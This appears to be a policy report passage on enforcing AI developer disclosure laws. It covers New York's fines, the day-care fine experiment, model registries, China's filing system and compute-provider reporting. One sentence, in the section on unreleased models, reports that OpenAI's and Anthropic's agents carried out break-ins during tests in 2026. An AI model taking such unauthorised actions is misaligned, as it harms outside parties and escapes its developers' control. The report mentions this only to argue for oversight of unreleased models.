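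The attorney general could seek a larger penalty by counting several violations. A developer that sent none of its four quarterly summaries in a year might face $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total. That would still be about 0.014 percent of OpenAI's reported revenue.

New York's fines are better suited to getting forms filed than to changing a decision about a dangerous model. A developer probably gains nothing by hiding from DIGIT, which knows where to find it, so even $1,000 a day may persuade it to send its addresses. But suppose its safety framework requires two more weeks of tests before a release, and each day of delay costs it $10 million in lost profit. Apart from any harm to its reputation or penalties under other laws, it would lose $140 million by keeping its promise and at most $3 million by breaking it.

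### Whether a small fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small may do more harm than no fine. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and when they were late a teacher had to stay behind.

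For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then a little under $3, for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Under Becker's model, fewer parents should come late once lateness costs them money. Instead, the number of late parents at the centres with the fine rose over the next few weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level. Lateness did not rise in this way at the other four.

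The six centres dropped the fine after three months, at the start of the seventeenth week, but lateness did not fall back during the remaining four weeks.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. One is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of her time as something they could buy. When the centres removed the fine, the service looked free. The other is that parents learned from the fine that the worst likely consequence of being late was paying 10 shekels. Their contract had set a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually refuse to take the child.

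The first explanation applies only weakly to AI developers. Parents knew the teachers personally, while few people at a large company would feel guilty about a late form. Developers also have no long-established habit of reporting training computation that a small fine could destroy. They do have a habit of publishing safety frameworks and test results, and most began before any law required it. A company that published these out of a sense of duty could start to see $1 million as the price of leaving something out.

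The second explanation applies more directly, because the RAISE Act states its maximum penalties in advance. A developer that had expected an unspecified but severe response from New York to a breach now knows the maximum penalty. The Act does not expressly empower DIGIT to close down an unregistered developer, although the attorney general might ask a court for an order under New York's general law against repeated illegal business conduct. Other laws also remain available, and developers will be more aware of them because of Bonta's suit.

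The experiment covered only ten centres in one city, and the fine added little to a parent's monthly bill. The fine did not rise with the length of the delay, so a parent who was already 15 minutes late paid no more for staying away for an hour. New York's daily penalty does grow, and paying it does not give a developer permission to remain unregistered. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also be public, unlike a charge on a parent's monthly bill. The companies in Thornton and colleagues' research had reason to fear bad publicity as well as fines.

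The day-care result is also consistent with large fines deterring people. If the centres had charged $300 for each late collection, most parents would surely have arrived on time. The risk is a fine that is large enough to look like a price but too small to deter, and $3 million may be such a fine for a developer deciding whether to delay a valuable release.

### Why developers may support these laws

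A company can want a disclosure law and still prefer not to disclose. In another example with invented figures, disclosure costs each of two developers $2 million, and each gains $3 million when the other discloses, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more or because neither has to fear a hidden rival project.

| | The other developer discloses | The other developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
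| **This developer discloses** | Gains $1 million | Loses $2 million |
| **This developer stays silent** | Gains $3 million | Gains nothing |

Each developer is $2 million better off staying silent, whatever the other does. If both stay silent, neither gains anything, although each would have gained $1 million if both had disclosed. Both would therefore benefit from a law that made them disclose. The merchants' campaign in Britain had the same structure, since each firm wanted to look up the others. But the law changes a developer's choice only if it is enforced, which in this example requires an expected penalty for silence above $2 million. If the expected penalty were lower, a developer that campaigned for the law would have the same reason to break it as its opponents.

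When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that without a legal requirement, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. New York's legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but concluded that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information.

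Developers also have self-interested reasons to accept these laws. Most of the large ones already write long reports on new models, and New York accepts such a report in place of a separate transparency report if it contains the required information. The law therefore adds little work for them, while a competitor that has published nothing has to start from scratch. Companies may also accept a mild law to avoid a stricter one, or prefer common rules to a different law in every state. In her statement on the first signing, published in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented New York's law as part of a "unified benchmark" with California. California, Illinois and New York still differ on audits and deadlines, so a company operating in all three has a motive to support a single federal law.

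The industry has been divided over the law. In the same release, Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York bill, accused AI "oligarchs" of last-ditch attempts to kill it. The developers that supported the law backed a version with penalties one-tenth of those in the December text, so their support does not show that they would have backed the original amounts.

### Free speech and trade secrets

A developer unwilling to disclose can also challenge the law in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts most readily accept requirements to state plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to say that clients who lost might owe other costs. Courts are much stricter with laws that make a company give opinions on a disputed subject.

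In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that stricter test to two California laws. One required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, since a company's definition of hate speech expresses a view on a controversial question. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. Companies had to give the state those reports only when it asked, so keeping a document out of public view does not remove the free-speech problem.

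The first ruling on an AI disclosure law, California's AB 2013, reached the opposite result. The law has required developers to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes. Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before it took effect. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation, because competitors could learn where its data came from and how much it used.

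In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its data was unusual in its sources or size, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning it. He also thought the free-speech claim was unlikely to succeed, because the law required information about datasets and did not make xAI express a view about them. At this stage a judge assesses only who will probably win, so the ruling did not settle the constitutional question. A developer with better evidence of its trade secrets might still succeed.

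Trade-secret claims against disclosure laws have succeeded before. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' property without compensation. New York and California have reduced the risk of such a ruling by letting developers remove trade secrets from published documents. A developer that removes them in New York must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

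The required safety frameworks and risk assessments are more exposed to a free-speech challenge than the register is. The register contains facts such as a company's address, while these documents require the company's judgment on questions that experts dispute, such as whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon. States can answer that the documents concern a commercial product and that the danger is far greater than that of offensive posts on social media. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the federal task force on state AI laws may still raise the First Amendment, along with the limits on state interference in interstate commerce. A notice stating only that a run had begun and how much computation it would use would be easier to defend than either document, because it would contain no opinion. A state that kept the notice confidential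 would also have a good answer to the trade-secret claim.

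## Proposals to bar the use of unregistered models, and China's filing system

A developer with billions of dollars in sales can afford New York's fines, but it could not stay in business without customers. Two proposals would therefore impose a market condition, making it illegal to use a powerful model that its developer had not registered. China already applies something similar to AI services that it thinks could influence public opinion.

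### A ban on unregistered models

In the earlier proposal, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what developers chose to disclose. They wanted each country to set up a register for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

Developers would tell a secure government office how large a model was, how they had trained it, what data they had used and what they knew it could do. They would not hand over the model or the data. The penalties for an inadequate or deceptive filing would include at least removal from the register. The law would also forbid companies, public bodies and private individuals to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

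If using unregistered models were banned, a developer removed from the register would lose every customer who obeys the law. Without the ban, removal would not hurt a developer that gained nothing by registering. The ban would also give customers their own reason to ask for proof of registration. It would affect an unregistered developer much earlier than the limits on unregistered firms' ability to sue in Britain and India, which hurt a firm only when it needed to go to court.

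The proposal also makes filing less burdensome for developers. The European Union's draft AI Act would have put details of each model in a public database and imposed other duties. Hadfield and colleagues wanted confidential filings and, for the time being, no further duties. This removes two of a developer's main reasons for not disclosing, public exposure and additional regulation, unless legislators later change the scheme. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, as the article discloses.

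### How customers would check

A year later Hadfield helped turn the idea into a detailed design. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) would require a developer to register a model before releasing it to the public if the model crossed any of several thresholds. The suggested thresholds include 10^26 FLOP of training, 10^14 tokens of training data and 10^12 parameters active while the model runs. They would rely mainly on customers to enforce the duty, with fines based on the developer's turnover, like the EU's, as a backup.

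The checking would work as follows:

1. The registry gives each model a unique identifier and issues its developer a digital certificate, similar to the one behind the padlock in a web browser.
2. A customer looks the model up on a public website, which confirms that it is on the register and reveals almost nothing else.
3. In the sales contract, the developer guarantees that the model is registered or that it does not need to be.
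4. If a business uses an unregistered model that should have been on the register, the regulator fines the business. The fine depends on how much it used the model and, for a large organisation, on its turnover.

McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste public money. They would focus enforcement on companies that build models into phones, search engines and other software, and might give these companies six to twelve months after the register opened to learn the rules.

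The guarantee in the contract matters because a customer cannot see how much computation went into a model. A model missing from the register may be illegal or may be too small to need registering, the same doubt that Stubbs's swindler exploited. The guarantee requires the developer to say which is true, and a customer who receives a false answer can sue. Suing is of little use if the developer is abroad or has no money. The registry could instead certify small models as exempt, so that every lawful model had a certificate, but then thousands of harmless developers would have to apply.

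Developers also change models after release, often without renaming them. Under this design, a developer would submit full details of a new version only if it exceeded earlier versions by a set margin in size, computation or data. The suggested margin is 20 percent. If the original took 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a version at 1.15 × 10^26 would need only a new name on the register, while one at 1.3 × 10^26 would need a full entry.

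### What the lost sales would cost

Suppose a developer has $1 billion in annual sales, 30 percent of it to customers who check the register. It launches a model without registering and then needs three months to complete its filing. Those customers would normally spend $300 million a year, or $25 million a month, so the developer loses $75 million in sales. The maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million, one seventy-fifth of that loss.

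The developer would lose less in profit than in sales, and some customers will wait for the registered version. If a third of the sales are only postponed and half of the remaining $50 million would have been profit, the developer loses $25 million, which is still 25 times the fine. The loss could also be larger, because some customers may sign with a rival and stay.

The difference is greater once the chance of being caught is included. If an authority had a one in ten chance of catching the developer, it would have to threaten a fine of $250 million to create the same average loss of profit. Under a bar on use, the developer loses its sales even if no official notices, provided that customers check whether models are registered.

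Access to those customers counts as a private benefit in the filing inequality because the developer gets it only by filing. If filing costs $2 million, as in the first example, the benefit covers the cost once about 2.4 percent of sales go to customers who check, assuming the same delay and profit. The market condition can therefore work even if most customers ignore it.

A ban on using unregistered models would have much less influence over a developer that gives its model away, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Such a developer loses few direct sales when businesses avoid the model, and people who have already downloaded it can keep running it. Fines on business users would still discourage them from using the model, but most of the pressure would fall on them rather than on the developer.

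### Whether officials would have less to do

McKernon and colleagues point to similar rules in other fields. Banks must verify who their customers are and where their money comes from. Pharmacies must check that the prescriber of a controlled drug is licensed. American employers must verify that workers may legally work in the country, and face penalties for knowingly employing those who may not. McKernon and colleagues argue that spreading the checks across the market avoids the need for a large public enforcement body. They contrast this with the US tax authority, whose budget and number of auditors limit how much it can enforce.

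The example of the British banks that asked for registration certificates gives the argument some support. There were millions of businesses and only a few banks, so checks by the banks could save officials a lot of work.

Frontier AI has the opposite structure, with few sellers and many buyers. If 20,000 businesses buy models from five developers, officials can more easily watch the five developers than convince 20,000 businesses that they might be fined for failing to check. A market condition is therefore more useful in AI for deterring nondisclosure than for saving on inspectors. It would save more work if it applied only to the large software companies and online marketplaces through which many customers get their models, because these are few and their lawyers already examine suppliers' contracts.

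A legislature would also have to decide how carefully customers must check that a model is registered. If it punishes only those who knowingly use an unregistered model, as with employers, some will avoid asking whether a model is registered. If it punishes everyone who uses one, a hospital could be punished for relying on a certificate that the developer forged.

### Registration as a sign of good faith

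Hadfield and colleagues expected the register to separate scrupulous developers from those with troubling motives. They accepted that most, if not all, developers that complied would mean no harm. They thought the register would still be useful because a company that avoided such a simple duty would give the authorities a reason to investigate it.

Suppose that 20 developers have models above the threshold and two of them are hiding something dangerous. One of those two registers, and so do 17 of the other 18. Two developers are then missing from the register, one of them dangerous. Officials who investigate one of the missing developers at random have a one in two chance of finding a dangerous one, compared with one in ten if they had picked from all 20.

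Registration itself is much weaker evidence of a developer's character. One of the 18 registered developers is dangerous, or about 6 percent, which is not much lower than the original 10 percent. Customers would be wrong to treat the certificate as a mark of safety, and developers would have every reason to encourage that mistake in their advertising.

The ban on unregistered models also makes registration a weaker signal of honesty. A signal separates two groups only if it is harder for one of them to send, and filling in a form is about as easy for a dishonest developer as for an honest one. Once both need registration to sell their models, both will register, and officials can no longer identify dishonest developers by their absence from the register. Officials would still get information about models, and they could punish a dishonest developer for a false entry because they would have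 its name.

Officials also have to notice that a developer is missing from the registry. This is easy with a company that sells a famous chatbot but hard with a group that secretly trains a model for its own use, which is the kind of developer Hadfield and colleagues most wanted to expose. Some honest developers will also stay off the registry because they have miscounted their computation or fear a leak, so a missing name justifies little more than asking the developer about it.

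### Costs to customers and the risk of a licence

A fine for failing to register costs only the developer, whereas a market condition creates work for its customers. If 20,000 businesses each spent two hours checking a model and amending a contract, at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $4 million, twice the $2 million that filing costs the developer in the example. A simple public website would reduce this cost, but every business would have to check again when it changed supplier.

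Customers would suffer far more if the registry struck off a model they already relied on. A hospital that used the model to summarise patients' records would have to switch it off or break the law, although it had done nothing wrong. Officials would hesitate to put thousands of organisations in that position over one developer's misleading form. The developer with the most customers would therefore be the safest from removal, even though a false filing about its model could matter most. Officials might share the reluctance that Lord Sumner expected of magistrates, and never carry out the threat to remove a model.

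A legislature could make removal easier to use by applying it first to new contracts and giving existing customers, say, six months to move. If new contracts account for a tenth of spending by the customers who check, blocking them for three months would cost the developer in the example $7.5 million in sales. That is a tenth of the earlier loss but still more than the $1 million fine, and no existing customer would have to stop using the model during those three months.

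The ban could also turn registration into a licence. If nobody may use an unregistered model, the registration office can keep a model off the market by delaying its certificate or repeatedly asking for more details. Hadfield and colleagues would let officials act against "inadequate" filings, and a hostile official could find almost any filing inadequate.

McKernon and colleagues recommend against including licensing or mandatory standards in the register, because they consider safety tests too immature to support either. They deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing by capability, limits on who may use the strongest models, and compulsory off switches among the laws it could later support. Hadfield and colleagues likewise call registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it. A developer that reads both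 papers has some reason to expect that its first filing will lead to further duties.

The statute could limit the danger of registration turning into permission by requiring the office to issue a certificate as soon as it receives a complete form, and to get a court's approval before removing a model. The drawback is that officials would check the form's contents only after issuing the certificate, so a false filing would remain valid until somebody found the error.

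### China's filing rules

China's filing system grew out of a register of algorithms. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, the government announced the register in 2021, mainly to cover systems that recommend content on social media. Providers had to report basic facts, such as their name and field of activity, and submit a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The government later extended the register to software that generates images, speech and text.

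China's rules specifically for generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English translation in AGORA), took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 17, anyone offering a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. An earlier draft would have required providers to apply for an assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The duty to file depends on a service's potential influence on the public and has no compute threshold, so a small model in a popular app may need a filing while a much larger one in a laboratory does not.

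Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") distinguishes the two procedures now in place. A company that offers its own model must make a national filing that explains where the model came from, what data trained it, what it can do, and how the company controls risks and content. A company whose app uses a model someone else has filed must register the app with the local internet regulator and explain who runs the app, which model it uses, what it offers and how the company keeps it safe. A company that heavily retrains a filed model may need a national filing of its own, but no published rule says how much retraining makes one necessary.

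Services already on the market must also prominently display the name of the model they use and its filing number, which is close to the public identifier that McKernon and colleagues proposed. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (October 2026) reported that such numbers had appeared in the network-access records of several iPhones sold in China. Apple had completed the filing for its AI features in July. The numbers appeared only for phones that support those features. The records of the ordinary iPhone 15, which does not support them, were unchanged.

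### How many services have filed

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing in China, and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration. These are the latest official totals, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025, Mondaq gives those for April, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives those for August.

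| End of | National filings | New per month since the previous date | Local registrations | New per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 748 | – | 435 | – |
| April 2026 | 868 | 30 | 530 | 24 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 61 | 731 | 50 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 | 955 | 112 |

ABC Color points out that these figures do not count models or companies. They also do not show what share of the services required to file have done so, because nobody has published how many were required to.

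The rise after April coincided with a national campaign against improper uses of AI. *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times, says that officials had removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents by early July. That total does not show how many products they removed for failing to file, because the campaign also targeted weak content filters, tampering with training data and missing labels on AI-generated material.

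The campaign probably caused some of the increase. Monthly local registrations more than quadrupled between the first four months of the year and the autumn, and many app makers would have heard that officials were removing their competitors' products. But the use of generative AI was also growing quickly. Some of the new entries may be a backlog of older apps, like the trials that sponsors rushed to register in 2005, in which case the monthly figure will fall again.

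### Removal from the market as the penalty

Article 21 sets no fine of its own. Officials first apply the penalties in China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws contain none, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service, which is the main threat to a company with many users. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

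Officials have applied the rules to companies that thought they were exempt. Mondaq describes an unnamed business that had connected its product to a model another company had already filed, and assumed that this filing covered the product. During a local inspection, officials told the business that its product needed its own filing or registration and that it had to fix this. A customer in a Western scheme could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a model's certificate covered everything built on it.

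Businesses do some of the checking. Huawei's app store now has a special review of filings, so an app maker without a filing number may be unable to reach Huawei's users even if officials don't know it exists. McKernon and colleagues had this kind of private enforcement in mind, with a single large company checking on behalf of many customers. But it has not saved the state much work. Almost three years after the rules took effect, the regulator was still running inspections and technical searches through its local offices and had opened a special channel for public complaints.

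### When filing becomes approval

The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, literally suggests putting something on record, but in practice a company has to satisfy officials before it launches. Mondaq also describes filing as a step before a service goes into normal operation. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing had cut the average time to two months by February 2026, partly by giving companies individual guidance. The two-month process and the guidance suggest that officials do more than record each filing.

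The officials' review covers politics as well as safety. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent their services from producing material that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Convergence Analysis concluded that the register was mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Officials can in effect refuse permission by not completing a filing, so the system is closer to licensing than to registration. The regulator's published list includes only services that have completed the process, so it doesn't show how many the regulator turned away or how many companies gave up.

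China's filing system is therefore strong evidence that companies will file when they must do so to reach the public. It is much weaker evidence that a government could get the same result with a simple register, because Chinese officials can remove a product quickly and companies know that they do. The system also shows that a government can use its power to exclude unregistered models to control what models tell people.

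The waiting time also has the useful effect of encouraging developers to apply early, even if the law sets no date. If the developer in the earlier example needed approval for all its sales and applied only on its planned launch day, a two-month wait would cost it about $167 million in sales. It would therefore apply at least two months before launch, but probably not until the model was nearly finished, because officials have to assess how the service behaves.

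### Models that never reach a customer

Customers cannot check whether a model is registered if it is not on sale. Article 2 of the Chinese rules exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and according to Mondaq, a tool open only to a company's own employees is also generally exempt. A Chinese developer could therefore train the largest model in the country and use it internally without making this filing.

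McKernon and colleagues chose public release as the deadline for registration. They argued that a developer cannot report early in a model's development what the model will be able to do or how much computation the later stages will take. Developers also make many versions that they never release, and registering each one would burden both developers and officials.

The paper acknowledged that a model could cause harm before release, if its developer lost control of it during a test or a thief copied its parameters. It noted that American regulators require registration of new drugs before clinical trials and of pesticides before manufacture. It recommended that governments eventually see AI models during development too, but said this would require many more staff and more cooperation from developers. This kind of register leaves out models that haven't been released, which is harder to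 defend after the harm caused by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents when they carried out break-ins during tests in 2026.

The market condition also gives a developer no reason to report a run early. In the worked example, the developer can avoid the whole $75 million loss by registering the day before launch, which may be months after the training run ended.

A legislature could adapt the medical journals' rule and delay the sale of any model whose developer had not given notice before training began. The delay could match the lateness of the notice, so a developer that gave notice three months late would wait three months to sell. A permanent ban would be a stronger threat, but it would leave a developer that missed the deadline with no reason to come forward.

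Such a rule would affect unfinished runs, because most developers start a run hoping to sell the result. It would have no effect on a developer that meant to keep the model for its own research or trading. A dishonest developer could also claim that training began later than it did, because its customers could see the date of the notice on the certificate but not when the chips started work.

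## Reports from chip owners and cloud providers

A developer that trains a model for its own use has no customers who could check a register, but it still needs thousands of chips. Many developers rent them from compute providers, which keep records of each job for billing. If the law required providers to report very large jobs, officials would have a second source of information about training runs, and developers could no longer assume that an undisclosed run would go unnoticed.

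### How a second report raises the expected penalty

Suppose a developer would spend $2 million on filing, gain nothing by it, and face a $5 million fine for not filing. If officials have a one in ten chance of discovering an unreported run, and always impose the fine when they do, the expected penalty is $500,000. That is less than the cost of filing, so the developer doesn't file.

Now suppose that reports from providers expose seven of every nine runs that officials would otherwise have missed. The probability of a penalty rises to

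p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.8,

and the expected penalty rises to $4 million, so the developer files. A legislature could get the same result without the providers only by multiplying the fine by eight.

| | Fine | Probability of paying it | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | $5 million | 0.1 | $500,000 |
| Officials alone, with a larger fine | $40 million | 0.1 | $4 million |
| Officials with providers' reports | $5 million | 0.8 | $4 million |

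Becker would have favoured the larger fine, because detection usually costs the state money. Here the providers already hold most of the records, so detection may be cheap, and a court is more likely to impose the smaller fine.

But providers' reports only help officials discover a run, and officials still have to punish the developer. The FDA could see on a public register that thousands of trial results were missing, but it never fined anyone. If officials fined only one in ten of the developers they caught, providers' reports would raise p, the probability of a fine, from 0.01 to 0.08. The expected penalty would then be $400,000, and the developer would still not disclose the run.

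### What a provider can see

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose adapting the rules that make banks identify their customers. The scheme would cover only customers whose total computation passed a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train the best models of the time. A provider would record such a customer's directors, ultimate owners and general purpose. Providers charge by the hour for each chip, so they can convert a bill into an approximate number of FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 percent and 80 percent of the threshold.

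Under their scheme, a provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile, for example because of links to a sanctioned organisation, unclear funding or an unusually large order. A well-known American developer planning a typical frontier run might match none of these, in which case the provider would not report it even if the developer had failed to notify the government.

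In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers keep records on domestic developers too, and compare those records with what the developers file. They interviewed six commercial providers and studied others' privacy policies to find out what providers know.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done |
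| Power use and network traffic | Usually, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training |
| Activity of individual chips | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the computation done |
| Code, data and the model itself | Normally no | What the customer is building |

A customer who rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days could perform at most 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the peak speed the European Commission uses for that chip. If the chips average 40 percent of that speed, the total is about 6.2 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. A customer with 5,000 chips could perform at most 3.8 × 10^25 in that time. Billing records can therefore rule out most customers, but they cannot prove that a large one crossed the threshold. They also do not show how the customer divided its computation. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much computation on the whole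 project as on training the final model.

Power and network records help distinguish training from other work, because training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with one another. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95 percent accuracy, but they doubt that this is accurate enough for reports to a regulator. Suppose providers run 400 large jobs in a year, 20 of them frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 19 of the 380 other jobs, so half the flagged jobs would not need reporting. That error rate is acceptable for choosing which customers to question but far too high for imposing fines.

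### When the provider's records and the developer's filing disagree

Heim and colleagues would have customers declare what a large job is for. If the job looks inconsistent with the declaration, the provider would ask for an explanation, as a bank does about a suspicious payment, and could refer the case to the regulator. Officials could also ask providers to check their records if a company releases a surprisingly capable model without having filed a disclosure.

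Many discrepancies would be innocent. A customer whose chips could have performed 3 × 10^26 FLOP may have trained four smaller models, none of which needed a notice. A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP when its provider's records allow for only 8 × 10^25 may have used a second provider as well. The developer should be able to resolve either discrepancy with its training records.

If it cannot, the provider could slow the job, suspend it or close the account. Heim and colleagues want to keep these sanctions separate from the checking and call for an appeals process. A wrongly suspended run could cost a developer more than many of the fines discussed so far, so a provider should probably not be able to suspend one based on a software flag alone.

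### The American rule on foreign cloud customers

The United States came close to requiring some of these reports. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The rules were meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21 of them. In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

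Commerce combined the two in a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. The rule would have required providers to identify every foreign customer and to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Providers would also have had to get the same information from foreign resellers of their services.

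The draft relied partly on a law that gives the president power over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. It therefore did not require providers to report an American developer's training run, however large.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called customer identification an important step despite its limitations. They advised Commerce to delay the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules.

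Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule. FR Tracker, a private site that follows federal regulations, lists none on its page *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended its instruction to collect reports on AI training, but customer identification had its own basis in the 2021 order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the identity checks as a working precedent, but Commerce only proposed them.

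A related rule took effect on 19 November 2026 under the export control laws. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure of computing power multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it processes. About 760 H100 chips reach the limit. Those chips would take more than four years at full speed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers much smaller than frontier developers.

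Katten reports that, under the rule, a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre will not say who its customers are. The supplier must then assume the worst, as Grossman's buyer does, and can do so because it knows it asked and got no answer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that data centres may have to find out who their customers' customers are, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

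Commerce's authority for the rule is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider shipped nothing to the user. The department had also urged Congress to pass a bill extending its powers to remote access. The new rule does not require anyone to report training runs, and it does not apply to American developers using American data centres.

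### Whether the incentive problem merely moves

A provider gains nothing by reporting a customer and may lose that customer. Heim and Koessler's estimate implies that a frontier run would bring a provider about $70 million in rental revenue. If a fifth of that is profit and the customer would leave to avoid a report, staying silent is worth $14 million to the provider, seven times what the developer in the first example would save by not filing. In 2021, some commenters on the American proposal warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if Commerce could restrict their accounts.

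The provider loses this money only if the customer can switch to a provider that doesn't report. If every provider large enough to host a frontier run had to report, developers would gain nothing by switching, and providers would pay only to prepare the reports from existing records. Few companies can host such a run, so one country could require reports from much of the market. It could not require them from providers abroad, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential.

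Providers may also need to fear a penalty before they will report. From 1972, American banks had to report certain transactions, but Egan and Heim say that regulators did not enforce the duty for more than a decade and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports from banks then increased sharply. This is a single case, but Thornton and colleagues found a similar effect among firms under environmental rules. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators should be willing from the start to impose substantial penalties on compute providers that deliberately break the rules.

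Penalties work less well when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would have to report its own failure to notify. The 2023 order's duty on cluster owners had the same weakness. Companies with close financial ties may also share an interest in silence. Heim and colleagues give Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, as examples of such ties. For such companies, p could remain near 0.1, however strict the law on cloud providers.

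Heim and colleagues suggest inspections, spot checks, licences for large providers and protection for whistleblowers. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to get approval before training a frontier model, also recommends whistleblower protection and more research on tracking the use of computation. If chip makers also had to enter each sale in a register, officials would know which developers owned enough chips for a frontier run and could question them directly.

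### No chips without a notice

A government could avoid much of this investigation by requiring developers to file before they get access to chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to start a very large job until the customer proves that it has notified the authorities. If a developer has reserved $70 million of computation for a run lasting half a year, each idle day wastes about $390,000. After six days, the developer has lost more than the $2 million that filing would cost.

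Unlike a ban on using unregistered models, this condition takes effect before training begins and covers models the developer never intends to sell. The provider only has to check a receipt from the authority, though it still needs a way to identify customers who wrongly claim that their jobs are too small to need one.

The condition is stronger for rented chips than for purchased ones. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a delivered chip. A developer with its own data centres could therefore ignore the threat of losing access until it needed more chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes reserving large numbers of advanced chips for compliant companies, which relies on frontier developers continuing to need more of them. The threat would weaken if their demand grew more slowly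 or chips became plentiful.

As with a register of models, the law could require the authority to send the receipt automatically, so that this condition does not become a licence.

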